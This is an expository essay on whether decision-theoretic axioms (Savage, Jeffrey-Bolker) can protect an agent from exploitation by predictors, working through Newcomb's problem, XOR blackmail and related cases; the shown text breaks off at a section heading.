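# Axioms and predictors: can a decision theory rule out exploitation by those who foresee its choices?

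## Predictors, news and the two cases that axioms must separate

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will result from its choice. Most versions of the theory work with acts the agent can do, states the world may be in, and outcomes that result from doing an act in a state. The agent has a probability for each state, which measures how strongly it believes that the state obtains, and a utility for each outcome, which measures how much it wants that outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The standard advice is to choose an available act with the highest expected utility.

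Much of decision theory starts from preferences, because they show in an agent's choices, while probabilities and utilities are hidden. A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, then there are probabilities and utilities for which the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. A typical axiom is transitivity, which requires an agent who prefers A to B, and B to C, to prefer A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that the utility function comes with a choice of scale. Adding the same amount to every utility leaves every preference unchanged.

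A predictor foresees an agent's choice with some reliability and can act on the forecast before the agent chooses. This lets the predictor arrange offers that cost the agent money. Whether axioms on preference can rule this out depends on how they treat the relation between acts and states, because the predictor manipulates that relation by making a state match an act that has not happened yet.

### How an act bears on a state

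The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. His argument uses dominance, the principle that an agent should choose an act that is better in every state. It fails because studying raises the chance of passing. The causal version of dominance avoids this mistake by admitting only states that the act cannot influence.

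So an agent needs the probability of a state *if* it performs the act, and that "if" can be read evidentially or causally. The evidential reading is conditional probability, Pr(S | A), which is the probability that S and A are both true divided by the probability of A. (It is undefined when the agent is certain not to do A.) An act can be evidence for a state that it does not influence, just as heads on a coin of unknown bias is evidence that the next toss will land heads, though one toss has no effect on another. Act-state independence, the condition that the choice of act makes no difference to which state obtains, therefore has a probabilistic sense and a causal sense. Both kinds of independence fail for the student, but in the cases that follow, causal independence holds and only probabilistic independence fails.

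Evidential decision theory ranks acts by expected utility conditional on the act being done. Causal decision theory ranks them by the outcomes they would cause, holding fixed the probabilities of whatever the act cannot influence. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two rules so that they differ in a single term. Let K stand for a full description of everything outside the agent's causal influence, and suppose for simplicity that K and the act A together settle the outcome, whose utility is u(A, K). With both sums running over every possible K, the rules are:

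Evidential value: V(A) = Σ Pr(K | A) × u(A, K)

Causal value: U(A) = Σ Pr(K) × u(A, K)

If the act also influences other factors, u(A, K) becomes an average over those factors, which both theories compute in the same way. The theories differ only in whether they weight u(A, K) by Pr(K | A) or Pr(K). In David Lewis's 1981 version of causal decision theory, each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how outcomes depend causally on the available acts. A set of these hypotheses that covers all cases is called a K-partition.

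A supposition function is a rule that turns the agent's probabilities into the probabilities used to evaluate a given act. Evidential theorists suppose an act by conditioning on it, and causal theorists by changing only what the act would bring about. In 1999, James Joyce proved a representation theorem general enough to cover both theories. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, stress that the theorem leaves the constraints on supposition as a free parameter, and they quote Joyce's view that the two theories agree about valuing and differ over "the correct epistemic perspective" on one's acts. Axioms this general cannot decide a case in which the two supposition functions give different answers. Deciding such a case requires more specific assumptions about acts and states.

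### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this sort, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The predictor is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of the people who take both, and the agent knows all this.

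On the evidential calculation, the box is 99% likely to be full if the decision maker takes one box, so that choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If the decision maker takes both, the box is only 1% likely to be full, so that choice is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision maker therefore takes one box.

The causal calculation starts from the fact that the opaque box is already full or empty, and the agent's choice cannot change that. Let p be the agent's probability that the box is full. Taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of p. Causal dominance also requires taking both, because the agent gets an extra $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty.

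The two theories can disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) shows that evidential theory favours one box at any accuracy above 0.5005, while causal theory favours two at every accuracy. The accuracy figure should be the agent's own conditional probability, given everything the agent knows. Neal discusses a contestant who knows that the predictor asked her only whether she studies philosophy, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice then carries no further news about the box, so on either theory she should take both.

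*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) counts a problem as Newcomb-like when an act provides evidence about the world beyond its causal effect. The evidential rule treats such evidence as a reason to act. Richard Jeffrey, who gave evidential decision theory its standard form, thought this natural, since he saw no real difference between preferring something as an act and preferring it as a news item, "for you make the news" (quoted in Gallow, *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*). Lewis thought it a vice and called it managing the news. The costly form of news-managing is paying to perform an act because it is good evidence about something the act does not affect.

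Isaacs and Levinstein share Lewis's low opinion of evidential decision theory but doubt that Newcomb's problem is a good argument against it. The right answer to that problem is still disputed, and other theories recommend taking one box for reasons unrelated to good news. One is Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, whose adherents choose the output of their decision procedure instead of the physical act, and regard an accurate prediction as depending on that output. A critic of news-managing therefore needs a case where paying looks foolish for reasons that do not assume an answer to Newcomb's problem.

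### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) devised a case for this purpose in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An artificial agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and an honest researcher who can predict the agent's behaviour asks it for $100 million. Yudkowsky and Soares later changed the setting to a private house, and their version is now the usual one.

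A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor, greedy but strictly honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what she would do if she received a certain letter. In the letter, the predictor asks for $1,000 and explains that it sent the letter only because either the house has termites or she will pay, but not both. The problem is called XOR blackmail, after the logician's abbreviation for this exclusive "or". The word "blackmail" is a little unfair, since the predictor threatens nothing and did not cause the termites, and Yudkowsky objects to it for that reason in the entry *termite dilemma*.

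Suppose that the predictor never errs and that the letter has arrived. If the owner pays, the house has no termites, because otherwise both statements would be true and the letter would not have come. If she refuses, the house must have termites, because otherwise neither statement would be true. So, given the letter, Pr(termites | pay) = 0 and Pr(termites | refuse) = 1. The evidential value of paying is −$1,000 and that of refusing is −$1,000,000, so an evidential decision maker pays. She would pay any sum less than a million dollars, which is why the trading agent in the original story pays two-thirds of the loss it fears.

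A causal decision maker asks what paying would cause. Let q be her probability, after receiving the letter, that the house has termites. Paying is worth −q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, and refusing is worth −q × $1,000,000. Refusing is better by $1,000 for every value of q, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

To many readers, paying seems plainly wrong in just the way Lewis described, because the owner spends $1,000 on an act whose only merit is what it indicates. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the case supports the charge of news-managing, but they prefer a case without an exotic predictor. In it, a prisoner's captors have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to torture him, and a light in his cell indicates the result with 90% reliability over two rounds. Whenever he sees a red light, the sign of torture, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. His captors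 erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he always chooses the same way. Paying makes a red light weaker evidence of torture, so an evidential decision maker pays even though the coin has already landed. Unlike the argument from the letter, this one rests on a contested view about how to update beliefs when one does not know which round it is, and Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a rival view would invalidate it.

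### The same table twice

It is hard to construct a theory under which the agent takes one box and also refuses to pay. We can see why by adding $1,001,000 to each of the owner's four possible results once the letter has come.

| Owner's act and state of the house | Payoff after the letter | With $1,001,000 added | Matching cell in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays, no termites | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | One box, opaque box full |
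| Pays, termites | −$1,001,000 | $0 | One box, opaque box empty |
| Refuses, no termites | $0 | $1,001,000 | Both boxes, opaque box full |
| Refuses, termites | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 | Both boxes, opaque box empty |

The payoffs in the third column are exactly those of Newcomb's problem. Paying corresponds to taking one box, refusing to taking both, and a sound house to a full box. Adding a constant to every payoff changes no preference, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. With a perfect predictor, the conditional probabilities also match, since a full box is certain given one-boxing and a sound house is certain given payment. Neither act has any causal influence on the corresponding state. A rule whose only inputs are the payoffs, the agent's probabilities at the moment of choice and the causal relation of act to state must therefore give matching answers in the two cases,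 so it cannot combine one-boxing with refusal. Under evidential theory the agent takes one box and pays, and under causal theory the agent takes both boxes and refuses.

The match does not strictly need a perfect predictor. Suppose that forecasts are right with probability R, whether or not the house has termites, and that the predictor sends the letter on the strength of the forecast. If t is the owner's probability of termites before the letter, then

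Pr(no termites | pay, letter) = (1 − t)R / [(1 − t)R + t(1 − R)].

When t is one half, this reduces to R, and so does the probability of termites given refusal. The owner then faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor of accuracy R. For other values of t the two conditional probabilities differ, but paying can easily still have the higher evidential value. With R at 99% and t at 1%, the probability of termites is one half given refusal and about one in ten thousand given payment, so the evidential values are −$500,000 for refusing and roughly −$1,100 for paying.

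Philosophers made a similar observation about the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Allan Gibbard and William Harper with the insight that "with a bit of renaming" the probabilities for Newcomb's problem also fit the lesion problem. Gibbard and Harper concluded in 1978 that a rational agent cannot both take one box and smoke.

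There are two ways to separate the cases, and both add an input. The first is to consider what the prediction controls. In Newcomb's problem the forecast determines whether the box is full, while in the termite case it determines whether a letter is sent but not whether there are termites. A rule can take account of this, for example by evaluating the possible responses before any letter arrives. The second is to argue, as Neal does, that the agent does have influence. He claims that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts, and that an agent who might be the simulated one has a causal reason to take one box, because that choice in the simulation causes the box to be filled. A simulated homeowner's choice would only determine whether a letter is sent. On this view the causal structures differ, and the cases are equivalent only if, as is usually stipulated, the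 act comes too late to affect the forecast.

### Failure and exploitation

Much of the literature says that some theories "fail" in Newcomb-like cases, but theorists disagree about which choices are failures. *New paper* (2017), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls taking both boxes a failure of causal theory and paying the letter-writer a failure of evidential theory. The paper it announces, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), presents counterexamples to both theories. Causal theorists accept the second verdict and reject the first. The philosopher Schwarz points out that if adherents of the two theories face the same boxes with the same contents, those who take both always leave with $1,000 more. Causal theorists therefore think the one-boxer fails, by forgoing that $1,000.

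The usual argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up rich. Wells replies in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that one-boxers do better because of their opportunities rather than their decisions, since they face a full box and two-boxers face an empty one. The argument from riches also supports paying the letter-writer, because among owners who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Anyone who dismisses these figures because the refusers' houses were already infested is using Wells's reply, and must explain why it does not work equally well for the boxes. Such an explanation is possible, but it has to appeal to something outside the shared table.

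Part of the trouble is that people on both sides rarely define success. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, cites Joyce's remark that causal theory "has it right" about Newcomb's problem and the opposite remark by Levinstein and Soares, and observes that neither includes a formal measure of performance.

Exploitation is a narrower notion than failure and easier to define. Predictor-based exploitation means gaining at an agent's expense by making offers or payoffs depend on a prediction of its choice. Newcomb's predictor does not exploit anyone in this sense, because it never gains anything and even the two-boxer leaves at least $1,000 richer. The letter-writer profits from every owner who pays, and this exploits news-managing because the method relies on those owners valuing good news about something they cannot change.

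Exploiting causal reasoning requires a different design. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which a researcher deploys a computer virus that will cost a trading agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher deploys it only when nearly sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is in place, paying prevents the larger loss, so a causal decision maker pays. An evidential decision maker also pays, because paying is better news than not paying, so the case does not distinguish the two theories. The Adversarial Offer does distinguish them, using a seller who fills boxes according to a forecast of which one the buyer will choose. A causal decision maker holds the probabilities of the boxes' contents fixed while comparing purchases, and so expects a profit from a purchase that loses money on average.

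## Savage: states that acts cannot affect

Holding the probabilities of states fixed while comparing acts is older than causal decision theory. The statistician Leonard Savage built this practice into *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the source of most later work on choice under uncertainty. Savage showed how to derive an agent's probabilities and utilities together from preferences among acts that satisfy his axioms. If consistent preferences were enough to keep a predictor from profiting, it should be possible to prove this from those axioms.

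### Acts as lists of outcomes

In Savage's framework, a state describes the features of the world that the agent cannot control and that help determine what will happen. An outcome, which Savage called a "consequence", includes everything the agent cares about in the result. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. For example, taking a bus yields a late arrival if traffic is heavy and an early one if it is light (Bradley 2015, *Decision Theory with a Human Face*).

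Savage treated every function from states to outcomes as an act and required preferences over all of them, including many that nobody could perform. For each outcome, there is a constant act that yields it in every state. If one outcome is "receiving £100 when inflation is low", its constant act yields this even in states where inflation is high. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann objected to including such acts. Savage replied that they serve like "construction lines in geometry" and need not be available. Bradley is not persuaded. One outcome of a life insurance policy is "paid out and dead", and it is hard to see what preference anyone could have about receiving that in a state where they are alive.

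The value of an act f in this framework is

EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all states s. The probability P(s) does not depend on f, so one set of probabilities serves all acts.

### The axioms

Apart from the requirement that every function be available, Savage's axioms are as follows. An event is a set of states.

- P1: The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
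- P2: If two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, the preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.
- P3: The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whichever event it supposes to have occurred, leaving aside events it treats as impossible.
- P4: If the agent would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, changing the prize does not change this.
- P5: The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
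- P6: If the agent prefers f to g, one can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing the outcome of f or g on that event alone would not upset the preference.

P2, usually called the sure-thing principle, concerns an event E and four acts, f, g, f′ and g′. Suppose that outside E, f has the same outcomes as g, and f′ has the same outcomes as g′. Suppose also that inside E, f has the same outcomes as f′, and g has the same outcomes as g′. Then the agent must weakly prefer f to g if and only if it weakly prefers f′ to g′.

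Savage introduced the idea with a businessman considering buying a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing which. Baccelli and Hartmann point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used this reasoning only informally, to motivate P2 and P3. The reasoning has the same form as that of the student who decided not to study because he would either pass or fail. The businessman reasons well because his purchase will not change who wins, but P2 does not distinguish his case from the student's.

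The most famous objection to P2, from the economist Maurice Allais, raises a different issue. In a draw from 100 tickets, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that pays nothing on one ticket, $5 million on nine and $1 million on the other ninety. If the ninety tickets instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the chance of $5 million, which violates P2. Bradley replies that losing a certain million brings regret, which should be included in the description of the outcome.

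Savage derived probabilities before utilities. Suppose an agent prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains to one that pays $100 if a certain horse wins. Savage took this to show that the agent considers rain more probable. P4 ensures that the preference would be the same for any other prize, and P2 ensures that the ordering of events behaves like an ordering of probabilities. P6 then allows the agent to divide the states as finely as it likes, for example by the results of a long run of coin tosses, and to compare rain with events of known probability until the comparisons determine the probability of rain. Once events have probabilities, each act is equivalent to a lottery over outcomes, and an earlier theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplies the utilities. If an agent is indifferent between an outcome and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance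 of the worst, the outcome has utility 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Bradley shows that one can give each of n states the probability 1/n, multiply the utilities in each state s by n × P(s), and represent the same preferences. So the theorem does not prove that P measures what the agent believes.

### Independence comes before the axioms

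None of these axioms refers to influence of acts on states or correlation between them. Savage assumed act-state independence before stating the axioms, partly through his definition of an act. An act's value normally depends on how probable it makes its good outcomes, as well as on what those outcomes are. But if an act is only a list of outcomes, two acts with the same list are the same act, so neither can be better at bringing about a good state. Bradley therefore finds the sure-thing principle compelling within this framework, "but only because of the special form that actions take".

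The single probability function carries the assumption as well. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, derives a consequence that is easy to follow in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that a contestant accepts that the predictor is 99% accurate and also gives the probability p to the opaque box being full. The laws of probability then require

p = 0.99 × Pr(one box) + 0.01 × Pr(both boxes),

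and hence Pr(one box) = (p − 0.01) / 0.98. If she thinks the box is 50% likely to be full, she must think herself 50% likely to take one box. At p = 0.9 the figure is about 91%. Spohn finds it absurd for an agent to have probabilities for acts that she can perform or not as she pleases. He concludes that a model which assigns an unconditional probability to an event thereby treats the event as probabilistically independent of the agent's acts.

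Bradley reads Savage as requiring states to be causally and probabilistically independent of acts. Savage himself wondered, in a passage that Spohn quotes, whether a theory should, or even could, treat acts as having no effect on events and events as having no effect on how well off the agent is.

### One problem, two tables

In Newcomb's problem, there are at least two natural ways to divide the possibilities into states. Prediction states record what the predictor forecast, and accuracy states record whether the forecast is right.

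| Act | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the states are defined by what was predicted, taking both boxes dominates, because it pays $1,000 more in each state. If they are defined by whether the prediction is right, neither act dominates, and the contestant has to compare expected payoffs. The prediction is right with probability 0.99, so taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, the same values as in the evidential calculation.

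The contestant can satisfy Savage's axioms whether she takes one box or both. Any agent who ranks all functions from states to outcomes by their expected utility satisfies P1 to P5, and also satisfies P6 if we subdivide each state by some irrelevant process such as coin tossing. How many boxes the contestant takes depends on her choice of states.

Each pair of states is independent of the act in only one sense. The prediction states are causally independent of the act because the forecast is already made, but the act is strong evidence about them. The accuracy states are probabilistically independent of the act, since the forecast is right 99% of the time whichever act the contestant chooses. They are not causally independent, because if the predictor forecast one box, the contestant makes the forecast right by taking one. According to Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision*,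 Savage's formula gives evidential decision theory if we require states to be probabilistically independent of acts, and causal decision theory if we require causal independence.

A strict follower of Savage requires both, and so can use neither table. Combining the tables does not help, because if the state says that the predictor forecast one box and was right, then the contestant takes one box and has nothing left to choose.

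Even the figure of 99% is hard to express in Savage's terms. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, explains that Savage's theorem assigns probabilities only to sets of states. If a state is compatible with both taking one box and taking two, no set of states amounts to the proposition that the agent takes one box, so the theorem gives that proposition no probability. The same is true of outcomes that depend on the act. A predictor's accuracy is the probability of a forecast given an act, so the theorem cannot express it. With the prediction states, the figure does not appear. With the accuracy states, 0.99 appears as the probability of a correct forecast, but the theorem cannot express that this probability is the same for those who take one box and those who take both.

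Elliott's argument requires only one state that is compatible both with doing some act and with not doing it, so it does not depend on act-state independence in either sense. Any useful decision table has such states, because without them there would be no alternatives to compare within a state.

Spohn would not count this as a defect. He argues that people reveal their probabilities in the odds at which they will bet, but that whether someone accepts a bet on her own act depends on what she stands to gain, whatever the odds. Elliott replies that people plainly do have degrees of belief about what they will do, and Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the main arguments that they don't. According to *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, the disagreement is often about terms such as "belief" and "intention". Whoever is right, the predictor uses a probability for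 the agent's act to set its offers, and an agent limited to Savage's probabilities cannot describe how those offers come about.

### Attempts at repair

One repair keeps Savage's formula but restricts the decision tables it applies to. In 1972 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting each result by the probability of a conditional, P(A > S), where A > S means that if the agent did A, S would hold. Gibbard's *A Characterization of Decision Matrices that Yield Instrumental Expected Utility* (1986) gives conditions under which Savage's formula, applied to a decision table, yields Stalnaker's quantity, a form of causal expected utility.

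Stalnaker's formula, Σ P(A > S) × u(A & S), reduces to Savage's only if two provisos hold. The first is that A has no causal influence on which state obtains, which makes P(A > S) equal to P(S). The second is that A and S together settle everything the agent cares about, which makes u(A & S) the utility of the outcome in Savage's table.

The provisos hold for the prediction states but fail for the accuracy states, as a calculation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Let p again be the probability that the opaque box is full. If the contestant took one box, the forecast would be right with probability p, and if she took both, it would be right with probability 1 − p. Stalnaker's formula then makes taking both boxes worth $1,000 more than taking one, which is the usual causal answer. But the provisos are not neutral, because an evidential theorist can replace the causal one with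 the requirement that P(S | A) equal P(S), which selects the accuracy states and favors taking one box.

A more ambitious repair is to construct suitable states for every problem. Spohn describes a method due to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in which a state is a function from acts to outcomes, specifying what would happen under each act. For the student, one state is "pass if I study, fail if I do not". Studying does not bring this state about, but it leads to the better outcome in it, so the argument against studying fails. Newcomb's problem has four such states.

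| State | Result of taking one box | Result of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Full whatever I do | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty whatever I do | $0 | $1,000 |
| Full only if I take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Full only if I take both | $0 | $1,001,000 |

A causal theorist gives the last two states no probability, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and so takes both boxes. Someone who instead gives them probabilities of 99% and 1% again gets values of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The two sides now disagree about how probable the states are, rather than about which states to use. Spohn notes that we have to read such states as claims about what would happen if the agent chose one act or another, and he would rather not assign them probabilities. Defining the states this way also doesn't guarantee that they are probabilistically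 independent of the acts. Even if the last two states are impossible, taking one box is still evidence that the box is full whatever one does.

Lewis's dependency hypotheses are states of this general kind, and more recent axiom systems are meant to derive them. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) derives both the states and the effects of underspecified acts from the agent's preferences.

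Fishburn also offered a way to avoid choosing states, by giving each act its own probabilities over outcomes. Spohn considers this the most natural model, but it is much harder to derive from preferences, because they must determine a separate probability function for each act. Fishburn and Michael Balch managed it only by assuming some probabilities that were not derived from preferences. The model also leaves open whether the probabilities for an act are conditional on the act or reflect only what the act would cause.

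R. Duncan Luce and David Krantz changed the definition of an act instead. In their theory of conditional decisions, published in 1971, an act is a function defined on only some of the states, and its value is its expected utility given that one of those states obtains. Spohn gives the example of someone who takes a plane and so cannot have a car crash, which means that flying need not have any outcome in the states where there is one. This handles acts that rule out a state, but it does not handle a 99% accurate predictor, because neither choice in Newcomb's problem rules out a full box or an empty one. Both acts are then defined on the same states with the same probabilities, as in Savage. If the predictor is perfect, we have to decide whether taking one box "rules out" an empty box, which is the question Newcomb's problem already raises. Elliott adds that Luce and Krantz's states are still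 compatible with more than one act, so their theorem doesn't assign probabilities to acts either.

The economist Jacques Drèze, who later published the letters between Aumann and Savage, began from moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Bradley uses health insurance as an example. Buying a policy may make illness more likely, so "good health" and "poor health" are not independent of the purchase. To apply Savage's theory, one would have to replace them with all the genetic, environmental and other factors that link the policy to the buyer's health. Drèze dropped the independence requirement and let the agent influence the states through efforts that nobody else observes. On his theory the agent has a set of attainable probability functions and values an act by the one that suits it best:

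V(f) = max Σ P(s) × u(f(s), s), where the maximum is over all attainable P.

Drèze also showed how preferences can reveal such influence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a tennis player will receive a prize for winning a match or for losing it. A player who can affect the result prefers the toss to take place before the match, while someone with no influence does not care when it happens.

Drèze's test also gives an awkward result for Newcomb's problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a large side bet pays if the opaque box is full or if it is empty. A causal decision maker does not care whether the toss comes before or after her choice. An evidential decision maker wants it to come before, because she can then choose the act that makes winning the bet 99% likely. The test therefore implies that the evidential decision maker has influence over the box, although by stipulation she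 has none. It detects what an agent treats as influence, but not whether she is right to do so.

### Is a problem without independent states badly posed?

A defender of Savage can reply that these repairs are unnecessary because the fault lies in the problems. A decision table compares acts against a common background, so the formula has no meaning when the background varies with the act. The student who refuses to study has drawn the wrong table, and nobody blames the axioms for that. In ordinary life a better table is usually available. Where there is none, the defender can say, as Bradley does of expected utility in general when a problem does not fit its format, that the theory "is not false, but inapplicable". Some philosophers go further and deny that a choice in front of a reliable predictor is a genuine decision.

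This is a good defence of the axioms as mathematics, and probably for most of economics. It is much weaker when someone creates such problems on purpose. The homeowner who receives the letter about termites cannot avoid the choice, because leaving the letter unanswered amounts to refusing. If she gets no guidance from her theory, something else will determine what she does, and the predictor can forecast that too.

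The letter says that either her house has termites or she will pay, but not both. Suppose she takes this claim as one state and its negation as the other. Because the predictor never errs, she is certain that the first state obtains. In that state, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so she pays, and she violates none of Savage's axioms. If she instead uses the states "termites" and "no termites", she refuses, also without violating any of the axioms.

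Using causally independent states protects her in the second case. But the same policy leads her to buy from the seller in the Adversarial Offer, where the boxes are already filled when she chooses. If she also requires the states to be probabilistically independent of her acts, she has no usable table in either case.

She might add a rule to decline any offer for which she cannot find states independent in both senses. This would defeat the letter-writer and the seller, but it does not follow from the axioms. In Savage's framework every act is a list of outcomes, and nothing identifies one list as declining. In Newcomb's problem it is not clear which choice would count as declining. A rival could also exploit the rule. If she is about to buy something cheaply, a rival who wants it can arrange for part of the price to depend on a forecast of her choice, and then buy it when she declines.

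## Jeffrey and Bolker: acts as news

Savage's theorem gives an agent no probabilities for her own acts, and she must find states that those acts do not affect. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed both restrictions in his book *The Logic of Decision* (1965), in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and the representation theorem. Their system is the usual foundation for evidential decision theory, so if any axioms on evidential preference rule out paying for good news, its axioms should.

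### One kind of object

We can picture a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "I take one box", "the opaque box is full" and "I receive $1,000,000" are all propositions, and we can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". To prefer A to B is to prefer that A be true rather than B, or to welcome the news of A more than the news of B. Jeffrey points out in a later book chapter, *Decision*, that you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that you cannot affect the weather. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, but it has no special place in the preference ordering.

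Jeffrey called the value of a proposition its desirability. If the states S exclude one another and cover all cases, then

des(A) = Σ P(S | A) × des(A & S).

When A is an act, this is its evidential value.

Unlike Savage's agent, Jeffrey's does not have to rank impossible gambles, such as one that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that Jeffrey's agent combines propositions only with "or", and each proposition keeps the probability she actually gives it. So she never has to imagine causal processes she does not believe in. Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of the theory.

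The axioms are as follows.

- Algebra: The propositions form a complete, atomless Boolean algebra. "Complete" means that any collection of them, however large, can be joined by "or". "Atomless" means that every proposition except the contradiction divides into more specific ones.
- Ordering: The agent can compare any two propositions other than the contradiction, and her preferences are transitive.
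- Continuity: If a chain of propositions, each implying the next, has a limit that the agent ranks between A and B, then the members of the chain close enough to the limit also rank between A and B.
- Averaging: If A and B are incompatible and she prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
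- Impartiality: Suppose that A and B are incompatible and rank equally, and that C is incompatible with both and does not rank with them. If "A or C" ranks equally with "B or C", then "A or D" ranks equally with "B or D" for every D incompatible with A and B.

Because the algebra is atomless, nothing in it corresponds to Savage's outcomes. Savage's example of an outcome was "a refreshing swim with friends", but the value of a swim depends on the chance of cramp, and the value of a swim with cramp depends on the chance of drowning. A proposition's desirability depends on the agent's beliefs as well as her desires, however finely she divides it.

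### What Impartiality tests

Impartiality is the least transparent of the axioms, so an example helps. Suppose that A has desirability 10 and probability 0.2, B also has desirability 10, C has desirability 40 and probability 0.1, and D has desirability −20 and probability 0.2. No two of them can be true together. The desirability of "A or C" is the average of 10 and 40 weighted by probability, which is (0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 40) / 0.3 = 20. The desirabilities of "B or C" and "B or D" depend on how probable B is.

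| Probability of B | A or C | B or C | A or D | B or D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 20 | −5 | −5 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 17.5 | −5 | −2 |

If B is as probable as A, joining either of them to C gives the same value. If B is more probable, it dilutes both the good news in C and the bad news in D more than A does. So an observer who sees only the agent's preferences can find out whether she considers A and B equally probable by joining each to a third proposition. Impartiality requires the answer to be the same for every third proposition.

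Broome admits that this explanation is slightly circular, since it uses expected utility to motivate an axiom from which expected utility is supposed to follow. He thinks Savage's P4, which ensures that bets reveal the same probabilities whatever the prize, is circular in exactly the same way. In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk named after Jeffrey's book, Bolker (1998) compares Impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry. Without Impartiality, some orderings that satisfy Averaging fit no combination of a probability and a utility.

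### Any table will do, but the probabilities are loose

Jeffrey's formula gives the same desirability however we divide a proposition into cases, a property called partition invariance. In Newcomb's problem, Savage's advice depended on whether the contestant used prediction states or accuracy states, but Jeffrey's is the same with either. With prediction states, the desirability of taking one box is P(full | one box) × $1,000,000, and with accuracy states it is P(forecast right | one box) × $1,000,000. Both equal $990,000, and taking two boxes comes to $11,000 either way.

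Joyce argues in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2000) that every reasonable theory of choice must have this property, and that even causal decision theory needs Jeffrey's system as its account of rational desire.

The price is that preferences no longer determine the agent's probabilities. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, sets out both the existence theorem and the limits on uniqueness. If we give a necessary truth desirability zero, then any number c that keeps 1 + c × des(A) positive for every A yields another pair of functions that represents the same preferences:

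P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + c × des(A))

des′(A) = des(A) / (1 + c × des(A))

Suppose a contestant thinks she is 50% likely to take one box and that the predictor is 99% accurate whichever choice she makes. Suppose also that she considers no outcome as bad as losing $499,000. If we count money in millions of dollars, measured from her overall expectation of $500,500, and set c = 1, her preferences equally fit someone who thinks she is 74% likely to take one box and that the predictor is right about 99.7% of one-boxers and 97.1% of two-boxers. Bolker's theorem, unlike Savage's, can express the predictor's accuracy, but the contestant's preferences do not determine its value.

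The probabilities are not unique because the test for equal probability works only on propositions that the agent ranks equally, whereas Savage could attach any outcome to any event. They become unique if desirability has no upper or lower bound. The forum post *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions another remedy, which is to take judgements of comparative probability as given alongside preferences.

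### News-managing obeys every axiom

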